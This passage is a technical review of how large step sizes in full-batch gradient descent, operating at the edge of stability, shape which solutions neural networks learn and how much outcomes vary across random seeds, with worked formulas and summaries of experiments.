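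Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026), in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, extend the theory to any number of layers. They show that finite steps shift the effective initialization by an amount at most proportional to the step size, so the solution approaches the gradient-flow solution as the steps shrink. Their convergence proof holds only for step sizes below a bound, although their experiments suggest that the true limit is higher.

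García Malaxechebarría, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, allow larger fixed steps and prove that with many inputs, the loss and average curvature under SGD closely follow a deterministic curve. But they draw a new example at every step, so there is no fixed training set that several solutions could fit equally well.

For networks with nonlinear units, no comparable formula identifies the final solution. Matveev, Fojtik and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability*, looked for the same trade-off in such networks by training fully connected, convolutional and transformer models with full-batch GD. As expected, the final sharpness and the sum of the absolute weights hardly changed while the step size was too small for GD to reach the edge. Beyond that point, larger steps gave lower sharpness and a larger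 sum. GD in the diagonal network similarly gives up a small sum of coefficients for lower sharpness. The effect on new data was different, however. Test error was never lowest where the sum was smallest, and in some settings it was lowest at intermediate step sizes. Large deterministic steps hurt the diagonal network because its labels came from a sparse rule, and image classification may have no such rule.

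## Which examples and features large steps favour

In the diagonal network, large full-batch steps shrank the oscillating coefficients, which belonged to the true features. Networks with nonlinear units don't have a separate coefficient for each feature, so researchers have asked which training examples produce the sharpest direction, and what a network learns about those examples once its weights start to oscillate along that direction.

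### Opposing signals

Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023), in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by full-batch GD, recorded the loss on every image, and picked out the images whose loss had just risen or fallen the most. These outliers came in pairs of groups that shared a prominent feature but had different labels. In one pair, every image had a bright blue sky, but only one group showed planes. In another, both cars and trucks had visible wheels and headlights. When the loss rose on one group, it fell on the other, and the next step reversed the change.

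Their explanation starts early in training, when the network can detect sky but cannot yet distinguish planes from birds. Sky appears mostly in images of planes, so the quickest way to lower the loss is to give every sky image a probability of "plane" equal to the share of planes among such images. At that probability, the gradients from sky images with planes and those without cancel. But because the sky feature is so large, a small change in the weights makes every sky image look much more or much less like a plane. Moving along the sharpest direction then changes how strongly the network links sky with planes, and at the edge of stability GD alternately strengthens and weakens that link.

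A two-layer linear model shows how a rare feature can dominate the curvature. In simplified form, its output is

c(b·x + wz)

where x holds the ordinary features and z is an outlying feature, which is zero for most examples and large, with either sign, for a few. Relying on z helps the examples with one sign as much as it hurts those with the other, so the best value of w is zero. The curvature along w is c² times the average of z². A feature of size 10 in 1% of the examples therefore counts as much as a feature of size 1 in all of them. As the network learns to use x, the outer weight c grows and the curvature along w grows with c², even though w stays near zero. So the sharpest direction can belong to a feature that the network hardly uses. Rosenfeld and Risteski prove this rise under gradient flow, but not the oscillation that follows.

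In their experiments, the oscillation seemed to weaken the feature. They passed a plain sky-colored image through the ResNet during training. The network's internal response to it grew quickly, the predicted class began to swing between plane and other classes, and then the response slowly shrank. In a VGG network trained with very small steps to approximate gradient flow, responses like this kept growing. A swing toward plane raises the loss on sky images from other classes and enlarges their gradients, which pushes the network to rely less on sky.

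Both runs used full batches, so the difference comes from the step size. But the evidence is qualitative. Rosenfeld and Risteski sorted the groups by eye, and the groups and the order in which they appeared changed with the architecture and training settings.

### Which examples gain at the edge

Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, tested the effect on chosen groups of examples. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 512 ReLU units on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of cars and trucks, using full batches, squared error and η = 0.01. When the sharpness first reached 200, they split the run into two branches. One kept the same step size and stayed at the edge. The other used half the step size, which raised its threshold to 400 and took it off the edge until its sharpness reached that value. They compared the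 branches at equal training time, so the smaller steps alone did not put the second branch at a disadvantage.

Four groups of 50 training images served as probes. Alignment in the table is the squared cosine of the angle between a group's gradient and the top eigenvector, measured soon after the sharpness reached the threshold.

| Group | Construction | Alignment | Branch with the lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|
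| Inliers | Images close to their class average | 0.02 | Halved step size |
| Boundary points | Images whose nearest neighbors belong to both classes | 0.09 | Halved step size |
| Input-outliers | Images shifted far away from the other class's average | 0.68 | Original step size |
| Output-outliers | Typical images with the wrong label | 0.47 | Original step size |

Staying at the edge of stability therefore helped the network fit the two kinds of outlier but slowed its progress on the other two groups. This is not obviously desirable, since one kind of outlier consists of mislabeled images.

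The central flow suggests why the effect differs between groups. Let α again be the upward pressure on the sharpness, −∇L·∇S, and β the squared length of ∇S. With one unstable direction, the average path at the edge follows −∇L − (α/β)∇S. If a group has average loss ℓ, the second term changes that loss at the rate

−(α/β) ∇ℓ·∇S

A group of examples gains if moving towards lower sharpness also lowers the group's loss. This movement slows the decrease in loss for the training set as a whole, so any group that gains is an exception.

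Kwag and colleagues used alignment with the top eigenvector as a proxy for ∇ℓ·∇S. When they computed ∇ℓ·∇S directly, it gave the same leading group as the proxy at 77% of the checkpoints, compared with 25% for random choice.

Kwag and colleagues ran a control experiment to test whether distance alone explains the gain. They moved the input-outliers just as far from the class average, but each in its own random direction. The alignment collapsed, and the differences between the branches largely disappeared. A group of outliers gains at the edge only if it pulls the weights in a common direction.

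When cross-entropy replaced squared error, only the mislabeled images still benefited from training at the edge of stability. Under cross-entropy, an example's gradient shrinks towards zero as the network becomes confident of the right answer. The input-outliers stayed aligned with the top eigenvector, but their gradients became too small for them to benefit. The mislabeled images still benefited because the network kept getting them wrong.

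Since the input-outliers were artificial, Kwag and colleagues also examined the ordinary training images. They computed the rank correlation between an image's distance from its class average and the alignment of its gradient with the top eigenvector. The correlation was −0.11 during progressive sharpening, rose to 0.39 at the edge, and later turned negative again. The positive correlation was thus moderate and temporary, and it doesn't measure how fast the network learned the images.

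The main results are medians over five random initializations, with interquartile ranges in some plots. Kwag and colleagues do not report the direction of the effect for each seed. A positive median means only that at least three of the five runs were positive, and one run could still be negative even if the interquartile range were entirely above zero. The experiments therefore show the effect's typical direction, but not that every seed shared it. The tests of adversarial robustness and of generalization to unusual inputs each used a single seed.

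In further tests with three seeds, which group large steps favoured depended on the data and the architecture. In a convolutional network both outlier groups gained, but in a ResNet mainly the mislabeled images did. On cat and dog images, the boundary points gained most until the experimenters moved the input-outliers farther out. On small ImageNet images, the input-outliers gained with two or three classes, but with five or ten classes every group did better after training left the edge. On the car and truck images, the input-outliers again gained most when training used SGD with batches of 128 instead of full-batch GD.

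The comparison covers the period after the split and before the second branch reached its own threshold. It shows that step size affects what a network learns first, but not whether the branches would end at different perfect fits. Kwag and colleagues distinguish the effect they found from a choice among equivalent minima.

### Neurons with a threshold

In one simple model, a large step produces a kind of neuron that gradient flow does not learn from the same start. Ahn, Bubeck and colleagues (2022), in *Learning threshold neurons via the "edge of stability"*, study examples that consist of d numbers. All of them contain random noise, and one, at a random position, also contains a signal whose sign is the label. A good classifier ignores small values and reacts only to large ones. The network is

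a⁺ Σ ReLU(xᵢ + b) + a⁻ Σ ReLU(−xᵢ + b)

with only three adjustable numbers. If the bias b is zero, noise from every position enters the sums. If b is negative, each unit has a threshold that blocks most of it.

Ahn and colleagues trained this network by full-batch GD on 300 examples with d = 200, and stopped every run at the same training time. The bias hardly changed at step sizes below about 0.0006, but at larger step sizes it fell and test accuracy rose.

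They explain the jump with an approximation to the early phase of training. Let A = d(a⁺ + a⁻), and let g(b) be the average output of a unit that receives only noise. In the approximation, the loss depends on A·g(b) and is lowest at A = 0. Close to that minimum, a step gives

A′ = (1 − ½ηd²g(b)²)A

and lowers b by an amount proportional to A². This works like the valley ½cx², with A as the position across the valley and b controlling its curvature. At b = 0, g(b)² is 1/(2π), so A dies out if η is below

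8π/d²

which is 0.00063 for d = 200. In that case b ends within a distance of order 1/d² of zero, as it does under gradient flow. With a larger η, A oscillates from side to side, and each swing lowers b until g(b) is at most 2/(d√η).

Just above the critical step size, the guaranteed threshold is small. At η = 10π/d², the bias b is guaranteed to end below −0.087. The same formula guarantees a bias below −1 only when the step size is about 23 times the critical one.

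Neither the theorem nor the experiment involves gradient noise, and b falls regardless of A's initial sign because the push on b depends on A². The result is therefore one of the clearest examples of a deterministic effect of step size on the learned function. The proof covers only the approximation and assumes that A is never exactly zero while it is unstable. The original classification task still lacks a full analysis. In a ResNet-18 trained with full batches on two CIFAR-10 classes, Ahn and colleagues also saw the biases fall steadily while the loss moved up and down.

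### Low sharpness and smooth functions

Low sharpness also restricts which functions a shallow ReLU network can compute at a stable minimum. With one input and one hidden layer, such a network computes a function made of straight pieces. A unit with incoming weight w and outgoing weight v adds a kink at which the slope changes by |vw|. In the two-weight network, the sharpness u² + v² could not be lower than 2|uv|. A similar argument for a perfect fit with squared error gives

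S ≥ 1 + 2 Σ g|vw|

where the sum runs over the kinks. The weight g is larger for a kink with many examples on both sides of it, some of them far away. At a stable minimum S is at most 2/η, so

Σ g|vw| ≤ 1/η − ½

Raising η from 0.05 to 0.5 lowers this limit from 19.5 to 1.5. Rebalancing v and w cannot avoid the limit, because it involves only their product. A large step size therefore excludes some functions under any arrangement of the weights.

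Mulayoff and colleagues proved the bound for perfect fits in 2021. *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended it to noisy labels, where a perfect fit would reproduce the errors in the data. The paper showed that full-batch GD cannot settle at a smooth minimum that fits such labels exactly unless η is at most of order 1/n², where n is the number of examples. In the paper's simulations, larger steps produced functions with fewer kinks. Predictions were best at an intermediate step size, because very large steps made the function too simple.

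They also proved that, away from the ends of the data, the prediction error shrinks at a nearly optimal rate as n grows. The proof assumes that GD finds a solution with training error below the noise level, which their experiments support but no one has proved. The bounds hold for every stable minimum, whichever seed leads to it, but many different functions can satisfy them.

*The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks* (2023) extends the bound to several inputs and shows that depth affects which functions a network can represent at a stable minimum. It identifies a function that stable networks with one hidden layer cannot approximate well unless the step size shrinks towards zero, although a network with two hidden layers can compute it at a stable minimum.

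### Why the bound weakens in high dimensions

The weight g is small for a unit that is active on only a few examples, so such a unit can have large weights without making the loss much sharper. Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, show that this loophole widens quickly with the number of inputs d. For examples spread evenly through a ball of radius 1, a unit that becomes active at distance t from the center has a weight of roughly

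(1 − t)^(d+2)

At t = ½ this is 0.125 for one input dimension and about 0.0002 for ten. A unit can also cut off a small cap near the surface of a high-dimensional ball in exponentially many directions. A network can therefore meet the stability condition with many units that each respond strongly to a few examples. Liang and colleagues call this neural shattering.

With d inputs, the gap between training and test error provably still vanishes as the number of training examples n grows, but in the worst case no faster than n^(−2/(d+1)). At that rate, halving the gap takes about 45 times as much data with ten inputs and about 1,450 times as much with twenty. For solutions kept small by weight decay, the known guarantee is about n^(−1/4) in any dimension, so 16 times as much data is enough.

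Liang and colleagues then trained a network with 2,048 hidden units on 512 noisy examples of a linear function of ten inputs. Full-batch GD with η = 0.9 reached the edge of stability, and each unit ended up active on at most 10% of the examples, while its weights stayed large. The mean squared error was about 1.105, compared with 0.055 for a run with weight decay and η = 0.01. A flat solution can therefore predict badly, but the two runs differed in both step size and weight decay, so we can't tell from them whether the large step caused the higher error.

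Kwag and colleagues found similar units in a small two-dimensional problem. Two units were active on most of a group of eight outliers but on at most 1.5% of the other points. Both had formed before the sharpness first crossed 2/η, so the edge of stability did not create them.

### Spurious and sparse features

A feature that predicts the label in the training set but not elsewhere creates a spurious correlation. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, trained networks on datasets that contain one. In a colored version of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the color of a digit matched its label in 97.5% of the training images. Shape always determined the label but was harder to learn. They trained most of the networks to 100% training accuracy, then tested them on images in which color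 carried no information about the label. Networks trained with larger steps relied more on shape and made fewer errors. The same pattern appeared with photographs of faces and, less directly, in standard CIFAR-10 and ImageNet training, where networks trained with small steps relied more on backgrounds and textures.

Since the networks already fit their training images, these results are evidence about how step size selects among different functions that fit equally well. The experiments reported averages over at least three seeds, but they used mini-batches of 16 or 100 images. A larger step also strengthens the gradient noise from mini-batches, so the results do not show how much of the effect is deterministic.

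The mechanism that Barsbey and colleagues propose does not itself depend on gradient noise. Early in training, the network relies on color and misclassifies the 2.5% of images whose color is misleading. Large steps make the weights grow quickly, which makes the network more confident. In a two-class example, let m be the network's raw output for the class that the color indicates minus its raw output for the other class. The cross-entropy is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ) on an ordinary image and ln(1 + eᵐ) on a misleading one. As m grows from 1 to 5, the misleading images' share of the total loss rises from about 10% to 95%.

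The two pulls on m cancel at about 3.7, where the network assigns a probability of 97.5% to the color's class. Rosenfeld and Risteski describe the same kind of balance for sky and planes. If a step carries m past that point, the resulting gradient weakens the network's reliance on color. With small steps, the network can keep its color rule and memorize the exceptions. In their experiments, the peak share of the loss that came from misleading images during training correlated strongly with accuracy on the unbiased test images. A full-batch version of the experiment would show whether the mechanism works without gradient noise.

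Some indirect evidence suggests that noise is not the whole explanation. Mohtashami and colleagues increased the gradient noise in neural network training while keeping the step size small, but this did not reproduce the benefit of large steps. They compared how well the networks performed but did not examine which features the networks used.

Noise is central to the proposed explanation for sparse features. *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* reports that the test error of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 ranged from 12% to 35% depending on the step size and its schedule. As in the diagonal network, the training loss leveled off with large steps and the noise persisted. Training longer in that phase improved the final network.

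The paper conjectures that this noise shrinks the gradient of the network's output on each training example. A ReLU unit adds to that gradient only on examples that activate it, so the noise would favour units that are active on few examples. The paper supports the conjecture with experiments on SGD-trained networks of increasing complexity. It also cites earlier work in which large full-batch steps led to flat solutions that generalized poorly. Liang and colleagues found rarely active units in full-batch training too, but the networks predicted poorly, so sparse activity alone does not show that a network has learned useful features.

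## Whether a deterministic rule gives the same result on every seed

Full-batch GD makes no random draws once training has begun, so one might argue as follows:

1. Without gradient noise, the outcome of a run is a function of the initial weights.
2. The preference for stable minima comes from the loss and the step size, which are the same on every seed.
3. Every seed therefore settles a tie between equally good solutions in the same way.

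A deterministic rule can give different results on different seeds, because the seed changes the initial weights. Those weights determine the outcome as long as training uses no augmentation or dropout and the hardware adds numbers in a fixed order. The set of stable minima is the same on every seed, because it depends only on whether each minimum's sharpness is below 2/η, where η is the step size. But training can reach different minima in that set from different initial weights.

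One weight is enough to show this. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses the double well

L(w) = ¼(w² − 1)²

to illustrate how GD behaves as the step size grows. The loss is zero at w = 1 and at w = −1, and the curvature is 2 at both, so both minima are stable for any η below 1. With η = 0.1, every start between 0 and 3.3 leads to 1, and every start between −3.3 and 0 leads to −1. If the initial weight is random with mean zero and a symmetric distribution, half the seeds end at each minimum, although no step involves any noise.

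### Solutions that mirror each other

The double well is one case of a general rule. The derivation is short and does not come from a published paper.

Let Q be an orthogonal matrix, which rotates, reflects or reorders the weights without changing any lengths. Suppose that applying Q never changes the loss, so that L(Qθ) = L(θ) for all weights θ, and that Q turns solution A into solution B and B into A. Differentiating both sides with respect to θ gives

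Qᵀ∇L(Qθ) = ∇L(θ)

and multiplying by Q gives ∇L(Qθ) = Q∇L(θ). A step of GD that starts from Qθ therefore leads to

Qθ − η∇L(Qθ) = Q(θ − η∇L(θ))

Transforming the weights by Q and then taking a step gives the same result as taking the step and then transforming. The run that starts at Qθ₀ therefore stays the mirror image of the run that starts at θ₀ at every step, so if one ends at A, the other ends at B. If the random initialization is as likely to produce Qθ₀ as θ₀, the two solutions are equally likely.

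This holds at every step size, even when GD oscillates or behaves chaotically. The Hessians at A and B also have the same eigenvalues, so the threshold 2/η excludes both solutions or neither. Gradient noise with the same symmetry would also keep the odds even, but the same starting point could then lead to either solution.

Seeds could still agree on a third solution that Q leaves unchanged. With two equally strong features, for example, the symmetry would allow every run to take exactly half of its output from each. It rules out only a consistent preference for one feature over the other.

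A small arithmetic task contains an exact tie of this kind. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 512 hidden units to add two numbers modulo 23, so that 20 + 5 gives 2, using all 529 possible pairs. After training, the weights of each unit formed a cosine wave with one of 11 frequencies. For a simplified version under gradient flow, they proved that the frequency that comes to dominate each unit is the one that starts with the largest magnitude and the best alignment between the unit's incoming and outgoing waves.

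If the initial weights in each layer are independent draws from one distribution, a unit that ends with a single frequency is equally likely to have any of the 11, whatever the step size. This follows from a symmetry of the task. Doubling every number modulo 23 turns each correct sum into another correct sum, so it only reorders the examples. Reordering the weights to match leaves the loss unchanged but changes each unit's frequency, and repeated doubling takes any frequency through all 11.

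The trained network used all 11 frequencies because it had so many units. The seed determined what each unit did but had much less influence on what the whole network computed. In a much narrower network, some frequencies could be missing, and the seed would determine which ones.

### Ties that a difference in curvature can break

Features in real data rarely match so exactly. When two solutions differ in sharpness, a step size η can exclude the sharper one on every seed if the stability threshold, 2/η, falls between the two values. In Nar and Sastry's example, which has minima of curvature 4 and 10, η = 0.3 does this. If the two values are 100 and 101, only step sizes between 0.0198 and 0.02 separate the solutions. Both are stable at smaller step sizes, and neither is at larger ones. To exclude a function, and not just one set of weights that computes it, the threshold must also be below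 the sharpness of the flattest such weights.

Even then, the rule excludes the same solutions on every seed, but different seeds can still reach different solutions. In the example with two correlated features, η = 2/3 excluded every solution that took most of its output from the stronger feature, yet runs from two different starting points ended with that feature supplying 47% and 16% of the output.

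Other differences between solutions can also lead most seeds to the same solution. In the same example, small steps from small initial weights favored the stronger feature because its weights grew faster. This happens consistently from such starts, but the cause is the gradient flow path, not the limit on sharpness.

The final sharpness can be almost the same on every seed. In Wu and colleagues' five full-batch CIFAR-10 runs with η = 0.1, it averaged 19.8 against a threshold of 20, so if no run exceeded the threshold, every run must have ended at about 19 or higher. We can infer little from this about the functions the networks learned, because very different weights can have the same sharpness.

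### Near the largest step size that converges

Large steps can make the outcome depend more on the initial weights. Liang and Montúfar proved this for the two-weight network, with loss ½(uv − y)². They showed that almost every start has a critical step size. GD converges to a minimum below it and fails to converge above it. With N = u² + v², the critical value is the smaller of 1/|y| and

8 / (N + √(N² − 16y(uv − y)))

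For a target of y = 1 and a start at v = 0, a step size of 0.4 is critical when the initial u is about 3.098. Iterating the update rule from values of u near this one gives the results below. This calculation is an illustration and does not come from the paper.

| Initial u | Final sharpness with η = 0.4 | Final sharpness under gradient flow |
|---|---|---|
| 3.080 | 2.07 | 9.69 |
| 3.090 | 2.24 | 9.76 |
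| 3.095 | 2.02 | 9.79 |
| 3.097 | 3.85 | 9.80 |
| 3.100 | does not converge | 9.82 |

Under gradient flow, a small change in the starting point makes a small change in the result. With a step size of η = 0.4, raising the initial u from 3.095 to 3.097 nearly doubles the final sharpness, and raising it slightly more prevents convergence. The large step leads to flatter minima, but how flat they are depends on the starting point in a way that is hard to predict.

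Liang and Montúfar's theorem covers every point on the boundary between starts that converge and starts that do not. Any region around such a point, however small, contains starts that lead to minima of every possible sharpness and starts that lead to the saddle at u = v = 0. The starts that lead to the saddle or to minima sharper than 2/η have zero probability. But any range of sharpness between that of the flattest minimum and 2/η has a positive probability, even when the initial weights come from a tiny region around the boundary point, so measuring the start more precisely does not narrow the prediction.

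They trace this behavior to folding. In the double well with η = 0.8, a step of GD replaces w by

w(1.8 − 0.8w²)

The update is cubic in w, so up to three different starting points can land on the same point after one step. A run that starts at 1.4 converges to the minimum at 1. One that starts at 1.6 jumps across the center and converges to −1, and one that starts at 1.85 jumps across twice and converges to 1. The bands of starting points that lead to each minimum narrow as the starting w approaches 1.87, beyond which the run diverges. The update is still symmetric about the center, so a symmetric initialization sends half the runs to each minimum.

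Adding a small penalty on the squared size of the weights makes the two-weight network resemble the double well. Only two best solutions remain, identical except that the signs of the weights are reversed. Liang and Montúfar proved that every convergent run ends at either the solution nearest to its start or the one farthest from it. When the step size is less than half of a value that guarantees convergence, almost every start leads to the nearest solution. Close to the boundary, arbitrarily small changes switch the result from one solution to the other. The boundary is a fractal with an estimated dimension of 1.249.

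### Deterministic descent that resembles random sampling

In the two-weight network, runs below the critical step size eventually settle. Kong and Tao (2020), in *Stochasticity of Deterministic Gradient Descent*, studied losses on which GD with a constant step size can keep moving forever. They added fine ripples to a smooth loss, for example

x⁴/4 + ε sin(x/ε)

with ε equal to one millionth. The ripples change the loss by at most ε, but their slope reaches 1 and their curvature reaches 1/ε, which is a million. At η = 0.1 the stability threshold is 20, so the small valleys between the ripples are far too sharp for GD to settle in. Each step lands at a nearly arbitrary point on some ripple, and its slope acts like a random push.

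Over many steps, the positions x spread out approximately in proportion to

exp(−2f₀(x)/(ησ²))

where f₀ is the smooth part of the loss and σ² is the variance of the ripples' slope. For a sine wave σ² is ½, which makes the density proportional to exp(−10x⁴). Physicists use the same formula for particles at a fixed temperature, and it also describes SGD under simple assumptions about the noise. In Kong and Tao's simulations, a single long run and a large collection of runs stopped at the same step both approached this distribution.

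Restarting from exactly the same x reproduces the same sequence, so the sequence only looks random. Runs whose seeds give different starting points have the same long-run distribution but are at different points when training stops. If the smooth part has several wells, the distribution can also depend on the starting point.

Kong and Tao proved the onset of chaos only for losses with one weight, and neural network losses need not have such regular ripples. However, they found similar behavior when they trained a network with 16 hidden units on airfoil noise measurements, using full batches. With η = 0.02 the weights kept fluctuating, while with η = 0.0005 they converged to a local minimum from the same starting point.

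### Predictable paths from different starts

Near the critical step size, a single step can move the weights across several valleys. Damian and colleagues describe training at the edge of stability as "far from being chaotic", but they are referring to a different regime, in which the weights stay close to the valley floor.

Self-stabilization is also insensitive to small disturbances. The direction of the jumps makes no difference, and the size of the oscillation when the sharpness reaches the threshold has only a weak effect. Damian and colleagues bound the swings in sharpness by a multiple of

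√(α ln(δ/X₀))

where X₀ is that initial size, δ is the equilibrium amplitude and α is the upward pressure on the sharpness. Reducing X₀ from a tenth of δ to a ten-millionth of δ raises this bound by a factor of only about 2.6.

Whether a step size is near-critical depends on the initial weights. In the two-weight network with target 1, η = 0.4 is close to critical when training starts from u = 3.097 and v = 0, but the critical value is 1 when it starts from u = 1 and v = 0. With the same step size, some seeds could therefore train in the predictable regime and others in the chaotic one.

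Liang and Montúfar saw both regimes in a three-layer ReLU network trained by full-batch GD on two CIFAR-10 classes. They kept the initial weights fixed and varied the step size. Over a range of moderate step sizes, the final sharpness followed a smooth curve close to 2/η. At larger step sizes, it jumped between almost all values below 2/η. When they instead fixed the step size and varied the initial weights over a two-dimensional slice, the final loss and sharpness formed fractal patterns.

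Being able to predict a run at the edge of stability also doesn't mean that different seeds will give the same result. In Damian and colleagues' theory, the constrained path starts at the point in the stable set nearest to the run's weights when it reaches the edge. Their theorem shows that a run stays close to its own path, but it doesn't show that the paths of different seeds converge. Predicting a run with the central flow likewise requires that run's initial weights.

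The two regimes may not be clearly separate. In *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks*, Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2025) trained networks on the MNIST digits without mini-batches or dropout. They chose 50 random initializations, made several copies of each with tiny changes to every weight, and measured how fast the copies moved apart. With a step size of 10 and changes of at most 10⁻⁸ per weight, the distance grew exponentially for about 30 steps and then leveled off. The average exponential growth rate was 0.68 per step, so the distance nearly doubled at each step.

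At step sizes well below 1, small differences did not grow in this way. Sensitivity appeared between η = 1 and η = 10, and near 7.5 it affected almost every initialization. Training also reached 90% test accuracy in the fewest steps there. *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026) focuses on this range because it combines strong instability with fast training. Later in these runs, the sharpness settled close to 2/η, so a run can be chaotic for its first few dozen steps and then reach an ordinary edge of stability.

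Growth at this rate also weakens the premise that the initial weights determine the outcome. A difference of 10⁻⁸, about the size of a rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic, would grow to 1 in about 27 steps. Unless the hardware repeats every rounding exactly, two runs with identical initial weights could end far apart.

Jiménez-González and colleagues measured the distance between weights, which does not show whether the networks learned different functions. They also drew the initial weights from a normal distribution with variance 1, which is much larger than usual for a layer with 784 inputs. With more typical initial weights, the sensitive range might begin at a different step size or be weaker.

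### Changing only the initial weights

A direct test would train one network by full-batch GD from many initializations, at several step sizes, and record which of several equally good functions each run learned. No published study appears to have done this. The most careful experiments on seeds use mini-batches in the same order for every run, which makes training deterministic too. They can test whether a deterministic rule gives the same result on every seed, but they can't show how much full-batch runs would differ.

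Several of these experiments compared variation from all random sources with variation from the initial weights alone. Summers and Dinneen trained 100 networks for each condition, and Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained 4,000. Dufour and colleagues scored their image generators by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images.

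| Experiment | Measure of variation | All sources | Initial weights only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summers and Dinneen, CIFAR-10 | Test images on which two networks disagree | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| Summers and Dinneen, language model | Predictions on which two networks disagree | 17.4% | 17.3% |
| Jordan, CIFAR-10 | Standard deviation of test accuracy | 0.160% | 0.158% |
| Dufour and colleagues, image generator | Standard deviation of FID | 0.438 | 0.294 |

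In the first three rows, results varied almost as much when only the initial weights changed between runs as when the data order and the other random draws changed too. Varying only the data order produced about as much variation. Any one source was enough to produce the full amount, so the total can't be divided into a share for each source. In Jordan's shorter runs, of four passes through the data, the sources did add up to some extent. The standard deviation was 0.45% when all of them varied and 0.38% when only the initial weights did.

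Changing one weight slightly had nearly the same effect as changing the seed. Jordan multiplied a single initial weight by 1.001 and kept everything else the same. After 128 passes through the data, the changed and unchanged networks classified 5.14% of test images differently, compared with 5.19% for networks with different seeds. Summers and Dinneen changed one weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent. The two networks' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass and by more than 10 points after three, but both ended at about 90%. The paths of linear models stayed close together after the same change.

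The image generators were less sensitive. Dufour and colleagues repeated training with identical seeds, so that only rounding differed between the runs. The final weights typically differed by 5% to 6% of their length, but the standard deviation of FID was only 0.047. FID summarizes a large set of images, so it may not reflect differences between individual ones. Still, the result shows that weights can differ without much effect on a network's overall behavior.

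Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (*The Butterfly Effect*, 2025) tested whether the networks end up in different valleys of the loss. They trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, copied it at a chosen moment, perturbed one copy, and continued training both with identical batches and augmentation. At the end they measured the loss barrier, which is the highest rise in training loss along a straight line between the two sets of weights. Perturbing a single weight at the start of training produced a large barrier.

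A barrier can arise between networks that compute the same function, because reordering the hidden units changes the weights but not the output. Kwok and colleagues used a standard algorithm to match the units of the two networks, but the barrier did not shrink. The networks' internal responses to images also differed more when the perturbation came earlier or was larger. A better matching algorithm might lower the barrier, but the evidence suggests that the networks learned different things.

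A longer step-size warm-up, larger batches, and a wider, shallower network each made training less sensitive. A longer warm-up keeps early steps smaller, so its effect is consistent with the full-batch finding that larger steps increase sensitivity. Combining a longer warm-up with the wide network still did not remove the barriers caused by perturbing the initial weights.

The distance between copies did not grow exponentially over training. In the MNIST experiments it did, but only at the beginning and with much larger steps, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

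Most of the variation in test accuracy that Jordan found between seeds came from the limited size of the test set. On an unlimited supply of similar images, the estimated standard deviation between seeds was only 0.033%. Networks trained from different seeds were about equally good but made mistakes on different images. They differed more in quality on unfamiliar data. For 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, the estimated standard deviation was 0.034% on ordinary photographs and 0.257% on sketches.

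Larger steps did not always reduce the variation between seeds. In Jordan's CIFAR-10 experiments, a step size of 0.5 gave the highest average accuracy and the lowest variation. Doubling it raised the standard deviation of test-set accuracy from 0.148% to 0.168%, and the estimated variance on unlimited test data rose about fivefold. These runs used mini-batches, so the larger step also increased the gradient noise.

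### When a run commits to a solution

If a run has already settled into a valley by the time its sharpness reaches 2/η, the edge of stability can change where in that valley the run ends, but is less likely to change which valley it ends in. The step size has more influence over which valley the run ends in if sharpness reaches 2/η before the run has settled into one.

In mini-batch training, sensitivity to tiny changes fades early. Kwok and colleagues found much smaller barriers when they perturbed the network after 0.5% of training. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, ran a similar experiment with perturbations of size 10⁻⁷. For a VGG-16 network, only perturbations within the first 2,500 steps produced a large barrier. For a ResNet-20, sensitivity dropped between steps 100 and 500. At about the same time, the network's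 tangent kernel, which records how learning from one example affects the output on another, began to change more slowly.

Summers and Dinneen reached a different conclusion about timing. They trained networks identically at first, then let the random draws differ. Final accuracy varied nearly as much when the draws began to differ after 50 of the 500 passes through the data as when they differed from the start. However, their runs received new random disturbances at every later step, which together amount to much more than one tiny perturbation. Accuracy can also vary between networks in the same valley, so their measure does not directly test commitment to a valley.

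Whether a run is committed therefore depends on the size of the disturbance. Halfway through training, Kwok and colleagues could still produce a barrier, but only with a perturbation about a tenth the size of the initial weights. The regular oscillation at the edge may be too small to move a committed run into another valley, but a large loss spike might be big enough.

A larger step size η makes training reach the edge of stability earlier. In one full-batch run by Damian and colleagues, with η = 0.02, the sharpness reached the threshold of 2/η after about 2,200 steps. If the initial sharpness is already above 2/η, the instability begins at the first step, when the run is also most sensitive to its initial weights. A large step then could change which valley the run enters, but the effect might differ between seeds.

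Warm-up delays the point at which the threshold 2/η is lowest. Kwok and colleagues raised the step size η over the first 2% of training, so their networks had become much less sensitive while η was still well below its peak.

Step counts from mini-batch runs don't transfer directly to full-batch training, which takes far fewer steps per pass through the data. Perturbing copies of a full-batch run shortly before and shortly after its sharpness first reaches 2/η would show whether the run commits to a valley before or after it reaches the edge. If copies perturbed afterward still ended in different valleys, the run had not yet committed when it reached the edge.
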